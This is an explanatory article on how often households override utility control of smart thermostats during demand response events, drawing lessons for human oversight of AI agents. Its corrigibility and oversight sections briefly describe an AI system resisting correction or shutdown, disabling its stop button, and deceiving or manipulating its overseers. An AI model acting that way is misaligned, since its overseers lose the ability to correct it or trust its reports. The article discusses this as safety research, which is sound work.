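# How often people override automated controllers, and what this means for keeping human override of AI

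## What counts as overriding an automated controller?

An automated controller is a device or program that adjusts equipment, or takes other actions, without waiting for an instruction each time. A household thermostat is a familiar example. Electric utilities began fitting home air conditioners with remote shutoff switches in the 1970s, according to *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty). Many newer programs work through the thermostat and let residents refuse an adjustment. The records of those refusals are now of wider interest because people have started to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer. In both cases a machine acts on someone's behalf, and that person is supposed to be able to stop it.

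Suppose a thermostat is keeping a home at 74°F on a hot afternoon. At 4 pm the utility, expecting heavy demand for electricity, sends a signal that raises the setpoint, the temperature the thermostat maintains, to 77°F. The air conditioner stops and the house warms. If it reaches 77°F, the air conditioner starts again and keeps it there. At 7 pm the setpoint returns to 74°F. The size and length of this change come from Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ*, which describes changes of up to 3°F for up to three hours, as often as 15 times a season.

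Those three hours are a demand response event, a period in which a utility tries to reduce its customers' electricity use. When the utility or its contractor operates the customer's equipment remotely, this is called direct load control. The US energy regulator, FERC, defines it in the *Survey on Demand Response, Time-Based Rate Programs/Tariffs and Advanced Metering Infrastructure Glossary* (2008) as the program's sponsor shutting equipment down or cycling it on and off, which fits the old switches better than a thermostat. The term has since been used more broadly. A research summary from the University of Michigan (2023) applies it to programs in which customers give up control of the thermostat but can often override it.

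### Accept, override, disable, leave

A resident who does nothing accepts the event by default. The utility can't tell whether that resident is comfortable, out shopping or unaware that anything has changed.

Overriding an automated controller means reversing one of its actions while leaving it otherwise in control. In the Seattle program, residents do this by returning the temperature to its original setting, at the thermostat or in the app, and the next event goes ahead as usual.

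Disabling an automated controller means switching it off, or setting it so that it no longer acts, until someone turns it back on. The California Energy Commission's *Joint Appendix JA5* (2022), a technical specification for thermostats, requires manufacturers to provide for both overriding and disabling. The occupant must be able to override any single event, and to alter or eliminate the default response, which is a change of 4°F. Other devices allow only overriding. Copeland, which makes the Sensi thermostat, explains that when an energy provider has set the schedule, the user can hold a different temperature for a couple of hours or more but cannot turn the schedule off.

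A household can go further and leave the program. In Seattle it does this by email, and the utility then stops adjusting the thermostat and ends the payments. Much of the industry uses "opt out" both for refusing a single event and for leaving the program, so published figures are easy to misread. A household that disables the feature or leaves can't override again, so a program may record fewer overrides because its unhappiest members have gone.

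A lockout is a period in which the operator prevents the person from overriding. The old switches were in effect a permanent lockout. Slides in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Demand Response Programs and Their Impact on Peak Load Energy Usage* (2024) note that homeowners had no way to override them and might not understand why the house was too warm. A "mandatory" event may still allow overriding. A thermostat manual on ManualsLib separates voluntary events from mandatory ones. In the messaging standard that the software company Zepben documents, the mandatory flag is a warning that a customer who refuses faces a penalty or ineligibility under the program's rules, but the flag does not by itself prevent the customer from refusing.

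Some AI agents show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Denying a prompt isn't strictly an override, because there is no action yet to reverse, but it has the same effect. An agent on auto-approve acts without asking about each action, so it is much closer to the thermostat, which changes the setpoint unless someone objects. Turning on auto-approve disables the approval check but leaves the agent running.

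### What a log records

The definition for California's 2016 thermostat rules, in Energy Code Ace's *JA5.5 Terminology*, counts any adjustment away from the programmed response as an override. A resident who moves the setpoint from 77°F to 76°F has therefore overridden the controller. Read literally, the definition also covers a move to 78°F, which reduces electricity use by more than the utility asked for. In Seattle, some events begin with an hour of extra cooling, and a resident who cancels it drops out of the whole event.

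Larger errors come from counting every manual thermostat change as an override. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed logs from about 27,000 smart thermostats, focusing on about 1,400 single-occupant homes. The average occupant changed the setpoint by hand 0.9 times a day. But more than half of the changes they studied replaced a setpoint that the same person had chosen earlier, and only about 30% replaced a scheduled "home" or "sleep" setting. Counting all the manual changes as overrides of a controller would more than double the true number.

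Override logs can also omit things people do to counteract a controller. The Department of Energy slides include a winter field study of three homes in rural Alaska, where researchers shifted the thermostat by 2°F for three hours at a time. Residents ended 22% of these events early, but in 67% they did something to get more comfortable, such as plugging in another heater. Three homes are too few to estimate a rate for anywhere else, but the study shows that a person can defeat a controller's purpose without changing the setpoint.

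The override rate is the share of controller actions or events that people override, so it also depends on what the analyst counts in the denominator. If 20 of 100 homes each override once during a summer with ten events, the analyst can correctly report that people overrode 2% of the 1,000 home-events or that 20% of homes overrode the controller. If the overrides were spread evenly across the events, the analyst can also correctly report that every event had overrides.

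### Corrigibility and override capacity

Whether an override works depends partly on the machine. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though most goals would give it an incentive to resist. At a minimum, the system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

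Later authors mostly keep the core of this definition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a system that stays open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) usefully distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. So corrigibility here means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown by its legitimate overseers and does not work against them. Whether a system meets this definition depends heavily on who counts as a legitimate overseer. For example, a thermostat in a lockout responds to the utility and not to the person standing in front of it, and whether that is a fault depends on which of them should be in charge.

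Making a thermostat accept an override is nearly trivial. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to build simple programs that stop at the press of a button. The difficulty starts when a system can consider other options, such as disabling the button or talking its programmers out of pressing it. Formal work on corrigibility tries to remove the system's incentive to do such things.

A machine can meet every part of this definition while its supervisor is asleep. Corrigibility is a property of the machine. Override capacity belongs to the person and the machine together: it is the chance that, when a controller's action ought to be stopped, a person notices, judges rightly, acts in time and succeeds. As a formula,

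C = n × j × t × e

where n is the chance that the person notices the action, j the chance that a person who has noticed it judges rightly that it should stop, t the chance that a person who has judged rightly acts in time, and e the chance that a timely attempt takes effect.

Here is an example with invented numbers. During the 4 pm event a frail parent is asleep in an upstairs bedroom that heats up faster than the rest of the house. The resident is at work, and the only sign of the event is a notification on a phone. Put the chance of seeing it at 0.8. Having seen it, the resident thinks of the bedroom and concludes that the event should stop with probability 0.9, gets to the app before the room is too hot with probability 0.7, and finds that the thermostat receives and obeys the command with probability 0.95. Then

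C = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48.

None of the four numbers looks alarming, but the parent is still more likely than not to be left in the heat. The designer can also use the product to decide where to focus effort. A perfectly reliable app would increase C only to 0.50, whereas raising t from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase it to 0.62. A lockout sets e, and therefore C, to zero, however attentive the resident is.

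Each probability has to be conditional, calculated only from the cases that got past the previous step. The people who notice an event are probably also the ones who act quickly, so multiplying the share of all residents who notice by the share of all residents who act quickly would give the wrong answer.

Research on human oversight of AI identifies similar ingredients. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as monitoring and intervening. Its success at catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. They warn that a poorly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024)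 argue that effective oversight requires causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. They class a malfunctioning stop button as a "pseudo-option", which in the formula means that e is zero and the person doesn't know it.

C has no separate factor for their fourth condition. A resident who knows the event should stop but doesn't much care will lower t, as will a slow app, though the two presumably need different remedies. Corrigibility mainly affects e, but a system that deceived its overseers would also lower n and j.

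### Why an override rate does not reveal capacity

It is tempting to read a high override rate as a sign that people are in control, or a low one as a sign that they have stopped paying attention. Neither follows. Let π be the share of the controller's actions that deserve an override, s the chance that the person overrides such an action, and f the chance that the person overrides a sound one. The override rate r is then

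r = πs + (1 − π)f.

Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people fail to detect automated systems' erroneous outputs (a low s) and other research in which people override accurate ones (a high f).

In another example with invented values, two people supervise the same machine. One is alert, and the other presses the button on about every tenth action without looking.

| | Alert | Inattentive |
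|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that deserve an override (π) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of overriding such an action (s) | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Chance of overriding a sound action (f) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Override rate (r) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bad actions let through, per 1,000 actions | 9 | 90 |

The rate is 10% for both, and the inattentive supervisor lets through ten times as many bad actions.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose the alert supervisor's override rate drops from 10% to 5%. The log would look the same whether the machine had improved, so that only 4.4% of its actions deserved an override and s stayed at 0.91, or the machine was unchanged and s had fallen from 0.91 to 0.41.

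Stopping sound actions can only raise r, so s can be no larger than r/π. If an independent check found that 20% of an agent's actions deserved stopping, and its user stopped 5% of all actions, then the user caught at most a quarter of the bad ones. Even s slightly overstates the supervisor's capacity, because it includes bad actions stopped by luck or for the wrong reason. For example, a person who overrides everything has an s of 1 without exercising any judgement.

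All of this assumes that somebody can tell which actions deserve an override. That is fairly clear with discomfort, because the resident is usually the best judge of whether the room is too hot, and nobody needs to inspect the air conditioner to find out. The utility may still regret the override because, as Liddell and colleagues note, overrides make it uncertain how much demand will fall. The case of the sleeping parent is harder, since the person who feels the heat doesn't have the app.

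An AI agent's command is even harder to judge. If the agent proposes to delete a folder, the user has to know what the folder holds, whether a copy exists and whether the task requires deleting it, and the user won't physically feel a mistake. The harm may surface weeks later, or never, and two competent engineers might disagree about whether the command was reckless. Anyone estimating s for an AI agent therefore has to decide first which commands should have been stopped, and a stricter or looser standard could change the estimate as much as a real change in the user's attention would.

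## How often do households override utility control of their thermostats?

In the larger sets of thermostat records, households override roughly an eighth to a third of demand response events. Overriding is therefore common, although most events run to the end. The rate varies partly because some afternoons are hotter and some events more disruptive than others, and partly because analysts differ in what and whom they count.

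### The published rates

*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,389 internet-connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019 and found an overall override rate of 12.9%. The average event began at about 3 pm and lasted three hours. Sarran and colleagues warned that these events do not represent every kind of demand response.

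Their records came from Donate Your Data, a collection of anonymised readings that customers of the thermostat manufacturer ecobee have agreed to share. Another team used the same collection for *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023), which found that users overrode 35% of direct load control events, nearly three times the earlier rate. The brand of thermostat can't explain the gap, since every device was an ecobee. The two teams may have selected different seasons, programs or homes. *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events* (Tomat, Vellei and colleagues, 2022) cites rates of up to 39% in earlier work, along with studies in which occupants barely noticed the events.

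The estimates for California agree better. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* reports that about 15% of participants overrode each event, based on 403 ecobee thermostats in the 2019 season of Southern California Edison's Smart Energy Program. The utility could call events between 11 am and 9 pm that year, for up to four hours a day (Southern California Edison, 2020). *Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, cites a rate of 14.8% for California in the same season, from Sarran's analysis. Both estimates come from donated ecobee data and probably include some of the same thermostats, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

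The most useful recent figures come from Peak Perks, a program in Ontario, because its evaluators published a range across individual events. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) covers nine three-hour events between June and September 2024, with about 139,000 participants on average. The program raised setpoints by no more than two degrees, and adjusting the thermostat during an event cancelled the change. Between 14% and 33% of participants opted out this way in each event, and the rate was generally higher on hotter days. The rates from this one program in one summer span nearly the whole range of the other estimates.

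*Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports that "up to 30%" of households override direct load control programs in general, but its source covers a single pilot. It cites "Navigant (2017)", which its reference list identifies as the final evaluation of National Grid's Smart Energy Solutions pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts. The pilot largely tested electricity prices. According to National Grid (2016), it ran through 2015 and 2016, covered about 15,000 smart meters, put customers on new pricing plans unless they declined, and allowed up to 30 event days a year. Smart thermostats were one of several technologies that customers could add, and the trade publication Utility Dive reported that about 1,000 of 11,000 participants took any of them.

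The 30% probably describes no more than about a thousand volunteers in one city, and "up to" suggests it is a maximum rather than an average. Ontario's rate was 33%, so 30% is not an upper limit across programs. National Grid (2017) reported retaining 98% of the pilot's participants after two years, so even if the override rate was high, very few people left.

| Source | Homes and events | What counted as an override | Rate |
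|---|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | 6,389 thermostats, summer 2019, events of about three hours | Interrupting an event | 12.9% |
| *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response* | 403 thermostats in Southern California, 2019 season | Departing from the program's setting | About 15% of participants per event |
| Huston and colleagues | About 139,000 participants in Ontario, summer 2024, nine three-hour events | Adjusting the thermostat during an event | 14% to 33%, depending on the event |
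| Pathak and colleagues, citing Navigant | Pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, 2015 and 2016 | Overriding the setpoint during events | Up to 30% of households |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Homes in the ecobee collection | Adjusting the setpoint during an event | 35% of direct load control |

Many programs don't publish an override rate. Bourg and colleagues reviewed evaluations of thermostat programs at three large California utilities, including the 2024 evaluation of the Smart Energy Program, and found that they generally lacked data on opt-outs. The state's protocols give utilities little reason to collect these data. They mainly require an evaluation to report the reduction in demand for each hour of each event, with its uncertainty, and an 11-year forecast (Southern California Edison, 2026).

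Metered reductions already include the effect of overrides, so a regulator who cares only about megawatts may be content with them. But they can't distinguish an override from a fault. In *Utilities and the Future*, Smith, Liddell and Wildie evaluated winter events in about 140 homes served by Puget Sound Energy in Washington State. One of the three thermostat brands delivered no significant reduction. Residents may have overridden those thermostats, or the thermostats may have failed to respond.

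### Several rates from the same households

Suppose a utility enrols 1,000 households and calls ten events in a summer. At 200 of them the thermostat is offline or switched off all season, so each event reaches the other 800. Of these 800 households, 520 never cancel an event, 200 cancel one each, 50 cancel four each and 30 cancel eight each. The total is

200 × 1 + 50 × 4 + 30 × 8 = 640

cancelled home-events out of 8,000, and the utility reports an override rate of 8%. A journalist with the same log reports that 280 of the 800 households, or 35%, overrode the utility. Both are right.

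Suppose that on another 400 occasions a resident changed the temperature by hand shortly before an event and then let the event run. Some analysts would count those as overrides too.

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled events, out of all enrolled home-events | 640 / 10,000 | 6.4% |
| Cancelled events, out of those that reached a working thermostat | 640 / 8,000 | 8% |
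| Cancelled events plus changes made beforehand | 1,040 / 8,000 | 13% |
| Households that cancelled at least once | 280 / 800 | 35% |

The share of households that ever override also depends on how many events they face. Liddell and colleagues record 15 events in Sacramento's thermostat program in 2024 and six in 2025. If every household had a 10% chance of overriding each event, independently of other events, the share overriding at least once would fall from 79% in the first summer to 47% in the second, even with no change in behaviour. In the ecobee records that Tomat and colleagues used, the average thermostat had only about 1.5 events, so the share of households that ever overrode would be much closer to the override rate per event.

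### Which actions count

Even organisations running the same program can count opt-outs differently. In Ontario's Peak Perks program, the system operator counts a household as a participant if it stayed in for most of the event. The contractor that runs the program requires the household to leave the thermostat alone from the start until, apparently, 15 minutes before the end. If a household overrides its thermostat two hours into a three-hour event, the operator still counts it as a participant, but the contractor counts it as having opted out. Huston and colleagues recommend making the definitions consistent.

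Tomat and colleagues also counted changes made before the event. They classed anyone whose event ended at a temperature other than the scheduled one as an overrider. A resident who gets a day's notice might lower the setpoint from 75°F to 72°F, let the event run, and have the thermostat return to 72°F afterwards. Sarran and colleagues would not have counted this resident, because they looked only at events that users interrupted. Tomat and colleagues' definition makes sense for explaining lost energy savings, but it is too broad to measure refusal because it also includes routine manual changes like those Kane and Sharma recorded.

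An override doesn't always come from a person. Bourg and colleagues sort thermostats by how they responded to each event, and their opt-out category includes cases in which a smart-home system changes the setpoint. A resident's own software can thus cancel the utility's instruction while the resident is at work. The result is the same for the utility, but such an override doesn't show whether a person was paying attention.

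### Which homes count

Besides overrides, Bourg and colleagues record whether a thermostat completes an event, rejects it or does not respond. In summer, a thermostat rejects the event if it is off or set to heating. One that doesn't respond has usually lost its Wi-Fi connection. If enrolled homes whose thermostats rejected the event or didn't respond are counted as having accepted it, the override rate looks lower than it was among people who had something to override.

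Utilities also don't always include every enrolled household in an event. ADM Associates' *Demand Response Portfolio* (2025), an evaluation for the utility Ameren Missouri, tabulates accounts by event and brand. On June 13, 2024, the program had 50,549 enrolled accounts, and the evaluators applied their savings estimate to 49,239 of them. Four days later, the program had 50,533 enrolled accounts, but the evaluators applied the estimate to only 5,524, presumably because Ameren had included only a small group. If 1,000 of those accounts had overridden, the rate would have been 18% of the accounts in the event but only 2% of enrolled accounts.

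Some utilities later remove thermostats from the enrolment list. Southern California Edison's *Smart Energy Program Terms and Conditions* allow the utility to remove a thermostat that has been offline for 30 or more consecutive days between April and October. Removing these thermostats raises any override rate calculated as a share of enrolled thermostats, because they could not have recorded an override while offline.

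Removing the people who override most has the opposite effect, and Bourg and colleagues report that California's utilities routinely remove them. If the utility in the example dropped the 30 households that cancelled eight events each, and everyone else behaved the same the next summer, its override rate would fall from 8% to 5.2%, even though the remaining customers would be no more willing to accept utility control than before. Southern California Edison tells reluctant customers that overriding a few events is better than leaving the program. Customers who take that advice raise the override rate, but they also save more electricity for the utility than if they had left.

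For one event in 2025, Sacramento's utility grouped customers by their savings in each hour of past events. It gave a two-hour event to customers who had saved electricity in the first two hours of an earlier event but not in the third. This design is sensible and probably kinder to customers, but it gave shorter events to some of the people most likely to override in the third hour.

Most of the households in these records volunteered. Peak Perks paid participants $75 to enrol, and the ecobee households volunteered a second time by donating their data. People who dislike the idea of a utility adjusting their thermostat are unlikely to appear in the records, so the published override rates are more likely to be too low than too high for the general population.

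The price of overriding also varies. Puget Sound Energy charged nothing for it. A small group of Sacramento customers, 573 in 2025, paid an extra $0.50 per kilowatt-hour during events in return for a slightly lower price at most other times. Running a 3 kW air conditioner for an hour during an event would cost them an extra $1.50. An override by one of these customers reflects a stronger wish for cool air than a free override does, even if the two look identical in a log.

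### A minority does much of the overriding

Households that have overridden utility control before are more likely to override it again. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) studied about 5,000 enrolled US households and found that a history of overrides was a critical factor in predicting responses to later events. Override rates also differed by building type and were generally highest in semi-detached homes. Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended strongly on how often occupants changed their setpoints in general.

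The analysis behind the 35% figure used this regularity to classify users in advance as "compliant" (they rarely override) or "non-compliant" (they often do). It used general information about behaviour and preferences, without any record of earlier events. An average rate describes neither group well. In the example above, 80 of the 800 households account for 440 of the 640 overrides, or 69%, while nearly two thirds of households never override.

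The Ontario figures set a rough limit on how concentrated the overriding can be. Since 33% of participants opted out of one event, at least a third of the homes in that event opted out at some point. If all homes had been equally likely to opt out, then even at the lowest rate of 14% per event the share opting out at least once over nine events would have been

1 − 0.86⁹ ≈ 74%.

Because some households override much more readily than others, the true share presumably lies between a third and three quarters.

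The program's own survey found a much lower rate. Only 18% of ecobee owners and 2% of Nest owners said they had opted out of an event. The samples were small (45 and 46 respondents), and the people who answered may have been unusually patient. But 38% of the ecobee owners said they had adjusted the thermostat to stay comfortable during an event, which the program counts as an opt-out. Some of them had probably overridden the utility without realising it, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. According to Bourg and colleagues, utilities infer from participant surveys that opt-outs are relatively rare, and the Ontario answers are a good reason to distrust that inference.

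### How much of the saving is lost

If 13% of households override, the utility might expect to lose about 13% of the reduction in demand. Sarran and colleagues found that the share of the expected reduction cancelled by overrides was of the same order of magnitude as the override rate. For California, Bourg and colleagues give both figures as 14.8%.

The match is a little surprising, because a household that overrides halfway through an event has usually already saved more than half of its share of electricity. The reduction is largest in the first hour, while most air conditioners are off. Something must offset these savings, possibly the extra work an air conditioner does after an override to cool the house back to its old temperature, which Liddell and colleagues describe. In Bourg and colleagues' field test, people who opted out also tended to choose a setting about a degree beyond the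 one they had before the event.

In a hypothetical example, a three-hour event would save a home 1.5 kWh in the first hour, 0.9 in the second and 0.6 in the third, for a total of 3 kWh. The resident overrides after one hour, losing the remaining 1.5 kWh of savings. The air conditioner then uses an extra 1 kWh to cool the house back down, so the event saves only 0.5 kWh. The utility loses 83% of the savings it expected, even though the resident accepted a third of the event.

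The study of 403 thermostats in Southern California found a far larger loss. About 15% of participants overrode each event, yet the cooling savings fell by 50%. For both figures to be right, each overriding household would have to cancel, on average, more than three times what an average household was expected to save (0.50 / 0.15 ≈ 3.3). This is possible if the people who override have large air conditioners or leaky houses and then cool them hard, but a gap this large would be surprising. Sarran's team studied the same state and season and found a loss less than a third as large. Both teams had to estimate how much electricity the air conditioners would have used without the event, so the disagreement may come more from their models than from the households. The later version of the study, *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023), extends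 the analysis to the reliability of California's grid.

*Effects of Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior on Residential Demand Response* simulated Quebec homes in winter. The simulated occupants overrode about 21% of demand response events, but electricity use at peak times still fell by 17%.

A randomised trial in Ontario by Huston and colleagues provides firmer evidence that a program can reduce demand even when many households override it. They divided 2,330 homes into two groups and alternated each month which group received the events. Between 18% and 26% of the homes receiving an event opted out of it. Demand across the whole group, including those homes, still fell by an average of 0.59 kW per thermostat, or 32%.

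The trial confirmed only about 60% of the savings the contractor had reported. Huston and colleagues point to differences in method rather than overrides, including the contractor's assumption that every air conditioner draws 3.5 kW. The contractor said its figures already included homes that opted out, and the gap was not closely related to the opt-out rate.

Households opted out more often on hot days, which offset some of the savings, but there was also more cooling to reduce. Demand fell by 0.44 kW per thermostat on July 15, when the average temperature during the event was 22.9°C, and by 0.72 kW on August 1, when it was 29.2°C.

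## What makes someone override at a particular moment?

Hot weather makes overrides more common, but it doesn't explain why a resident who tolerates an event at 4:20 cancels it at 4:40. In the example of the 4 pm event, the utility raises the setpoint and the room warms, quickly in a leaky house and slowly in a well-insulated one. The resident notices, and turns the setpoint back down once the discomfort outweighs the trouble of getting up or finding the app. A smart thermostat can log the setpoint, the room temperature and the manual change, but researchers have to infer what the resident noticed and weighed from the timing and size of that change.

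### The time before an override

Kane and Sharma modelled this delay with the ecobee records. In the 1,410 single-occupant homes, half of the 2°F manual changes came within 28 minutes and half of the 8°F changes within 15. The times were nearly the same across all 27,764 thermostats, at 29 to 30 minutes and 17 to 18 minutes. *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications* (Sharma, 2025) gives the same figures for the single-occupant homes, but they come from the same analysis and so don't confirm it independently.

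Kane and Sharma measured the delay from the last setpoint change, whether by a schedule or the resident, to the next manual change. They counted a manual change only if it came within two hours and the motion sensors suggested that someone was home throughout. When someone is home, the sensors detect them only about a third of the time, so Kane and Sharma filled in gaps of up to 30 minutes between detections. Filling in longer gaps would have made the measured delays longer.

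For changes that increased cooling, the fitted curve is roughly

t = 32 × e^(−0.083d),

where t is the median delay in minutes and d is the size of the manual change in °F. Each extra degree shortens the delay by about 8%.

More than half of the manual changes behind this curve followed a setting the same person had chosen, so the curve often measures how long people took to change their own settings. The records also contained too few demand response events to analyse separately. And the curve includes only changes that people actually made. Suppose a utility raises the setpoint by 2°F in 100 homes and 16 residents override, half of them within 30 minutes. After half an hour, eight residents have overridden, not 50. Kane and Sharma conclude that half of occupants will correct a 2°F change in less than about 30 minutes, but that figure applies only to occupants who made a change.

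A utility also couldn't use the curve to predict when a particular resident will override. Sharma reports a typical prediction error of 55 to 58 minutes, compared with 62 to 64 for a model that assumes the same delay for everyone, so knowing the size of the change helps a little.

The size of a setpoint change is only a proxy for discomfort. Some people believe that a bigger change cools the room faster, like opening a valve wider, so a resident who is 2°F too warm may lower the setpoint by 5°F. About a fifth of users made several further changes in a row after a first manual one, which Kane and Sharma take as a sign of this belief. In other cases, the size may reflect how far the controller had moved the setpoint. If a schedule raises it by 8°F for an empty house while a resident is home, the resident may see the display and put it straight back. The log then records a large, fast override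 by someone who still feels fine. Few houses warm by 8°F in 15 minutes, so this probably explains some of the pattern. Kane and Sharma originally called the size of the change the "degree of discomfort", but Sharma's dissertation uses a better name, the "degree of override".

### Noticing the change

In the single-occupant homes, 24% of the manual changes came within ten minutes of the previous setpoint change. The temperature usually changes very little in that time, so these people had presumably seen or heard the thermostat respond, or knew the schedule. *Enhancing Participation in Residential Demand Response*, by Nambiar, Rosenberg and colleagues, cites earlier fieldwork in which people noticed events from how warm they felt, the temperature of surfaces and equipment noise.

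Participants in five apartments for older people in Stockton, California, and three houses in Cordova, Alaska, said they couldn't tell when an event was under way, but some overrode events anyway. A person can feel cold and turn up the heating without knowing that a utility has turned it down. Some Ontario customers apparently did the same with their cooling. This hardly matters for ordinary comfort, but it matters more when the event endangers someone who can't feel it or can't reach the thermostat, because a resident who doesn't know an event is happening has no reason to check on that person.

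Notifications, the obvious remedy, don't always reach people. The field test by Bourg and colleagues covered 75 thermostats in 63 California homes, with 54 events between February 2023 and July 2025. Olivine, a company that controls home devices for energy programs, ran the test with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A separate team interviewed nine participants, and none of those with one of the two thermostat brands had seen the notices on the device or in the app.

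Too many notifications may be worse than too few. In May 2025 Olivine tried to make the setpoint follow the hourly price of electricity by sending a new signal at the start of each hour, so residents could receive up to seven notifications in a single control period. No device completed every signal on any test day. Bourg and colleagues attributed this to notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction, and they left the whole period out of their savings estimates.

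Fatigue may be the explanation, but this test can't show it. Rejections were more common than in any other test period, and according to the paper, this brand's thermostats rejected signals only when they were not in cooling mode. In mild May weather, many residents may simply have had the cooling off. Completing every signal is also harder when there are more signals. A device with an 80% chance of completing each signal would complete seven in a row only 21% of the time, if the chances were independent. That alone wouldn't reduce the number of devices completing every signal to zero, but together with the weather it leaves less for fatigue to explain. A fair test would send one notification to some homes and seven to others on the same days.

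### Discomfort over a long event

Sharma's dissertation compares three theories of what happens between noticing and acting. In the first, people override after a fixed delay, whatever the temperature. In the second, they override as soon as the room leaves their comfort zone. Sharma proposes a third, "thermal frustration", in which discomfort builds up until it passes a threshold:

F(now) = αF(before) + β(T − T*).

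F is frustration, T is the room temperature and T* is the temperature the person prefers. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of their earlier discomfort the person carries forward, and β sets how strongly the present discomfort counts. If the motion sensor detects nobody, F returns to zero.

This example uses invented values: α = 0.9, β = 1, a reading every five minutes and a threshold of 12. If the room stays 4°F too warm, the resident overrides after 20 minutes. At 2°F too warm, it takes 45 minutes. At 1°F, frustration levels off at 10, so the resident never overrides. The theory can therefore explain why people override sooner when they are more uncomfortable, and why many sit through an entire event in a room they find slightly too warm.

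The frustration theory predicts overrides poorly. Sharma fitted all three theories to 634 thermostats, each with at least 25 manual changes, and tried to exclude changes that were part of a daily routine. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, all three scored between 0.10 and 0.11. On a second measure, the frustration theory did best with 49.4, against 47.1 for the comfort zone theory and 39.0 for the fixed delay theory. But guessing scores 50 on the usual version of that measure. Sharma acknowledges that these results don't establish that the frustration theory is better than the comfort zone theory.

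The field studies suggest that people override more often during longer events. According to Kane and Sharma, the "up to 30%" override rate from the Worcester pilot occurred in an eight-hour event, while the rate in a three-hour event was 10%. In *Assessing Thermal Comfort and Participation in Residential Demand Flexibility Programs* (2025), Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues scheduled 60 winter events across the three Alaska homes, lowering the heating setpoint by 1°F to 6°F for one to three hours. Nobody overrode a one-hour event. Residents overrode or switched on other heaters more often in two-hour events, and more often still in three-hour ones. In two-hour events, lowering the setpoint by 6°F rather than 2°F made little visible difference.

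Accumulating frustration would produce roughly this pattern, but it could also appear if residents overrode once the temperature fell below their comfort zone. A house that cools slowly gets colder during a longer event, so the residents may have been responding to the temperature at the end rather than to the hours before. Three households are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since some types of event ran only three times.

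Utilities sometimes cool a house before a summer event so that it takes longer to become uncomfortable. In the Stockton apartments, precooled events generally had fewer overrides, and preheating had a similar effect in Alaska. Olivine, however, found slightly more opt-outs on precooled days, almost all of them after the precooling had ended. One possible reason is that precooling makes the later temperature rise larger. A home that goes from 74°F to 77°F warms by 3°F, but one that is first cooled to 72°F warms by 5°F. Olivine's interviewees said they were more sensitive to the temperature after precooling, and one complained of a "larger than typical temperature swing".

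Neither result is strong. The Stockton residents had just received ceiling fans, which may have made the later warming easier to bear. Olivine's comparison covered only one of its two thermostat brands, over two summers. In 2024 all the precooled days fell in the first week and the others in the second, so a change in the weather or the novelty of the test could have produced the difference. In 2025 the company alternated the two kinds of day, which is a better design, but the sample was still small. Bourg and colleagues say the finding justifies larger studies and advise utilities to be cautious about precooling in the meantime.

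Olivine's opt-out rate also stayed steady as the weather got hotter, while opt-outs in Ontario generally rose with the temperature. The Ontario program was far larger, so its figures deserve much more weight.

### From discomfort to action

Feeling uncomfortable isn't enough to make someone act, even when they could easily end the discomfort. During the Alaska events, the researchers texted residents short surveys and asked those who wanted to be warmer whether they would adjust the thermostat, wait for a while or do nothing. People wanted more warmth at a wide range of indoor temperatures, but they chose to adjust the thermostat only when the room was below 65°F. There were only 30 responses, so the exact figure means little outside those homes.

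Pathak and colleagues asked about motives more directly, by sending short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 homes in Massachusetts and Colorado. Some surveys arrived at random times and others just after a person had adjusted the thermostat. People gave a reason for what they had done in 220 responses. In 118 of these, they were reacting to feeling too hot or too cold. They mentioned conditions outdoors in 36, another person in 19, a routine in 18 and money in one. Some responses fell into several categories.

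The 54% figure for discomfort also covers reasons for opening windows, closing blinds and changing clothes, and the homes were not going through demand response events, so it is not the share of thermostat overrides caused by discomfort. But the answers show why a model that contains only temperature will miss some overrides. If one person is comfortable and another complains, the thermostat records a single change but not the conversation.

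It is unclear whether people try other remedies before they touch the thermostat. According to the paper's abstract, changes of clothing and activity were less likely around thermostat adjustments, but according to its results section they were more likely. In both, people were more likely to have used a fan. Portable heaters appeared only in the randomly timed surveys, which suggests that people tend to use either the heater or the thermostat. That would fit the Alaska homes, where residents sometimes lit a wood stove and left the event running.

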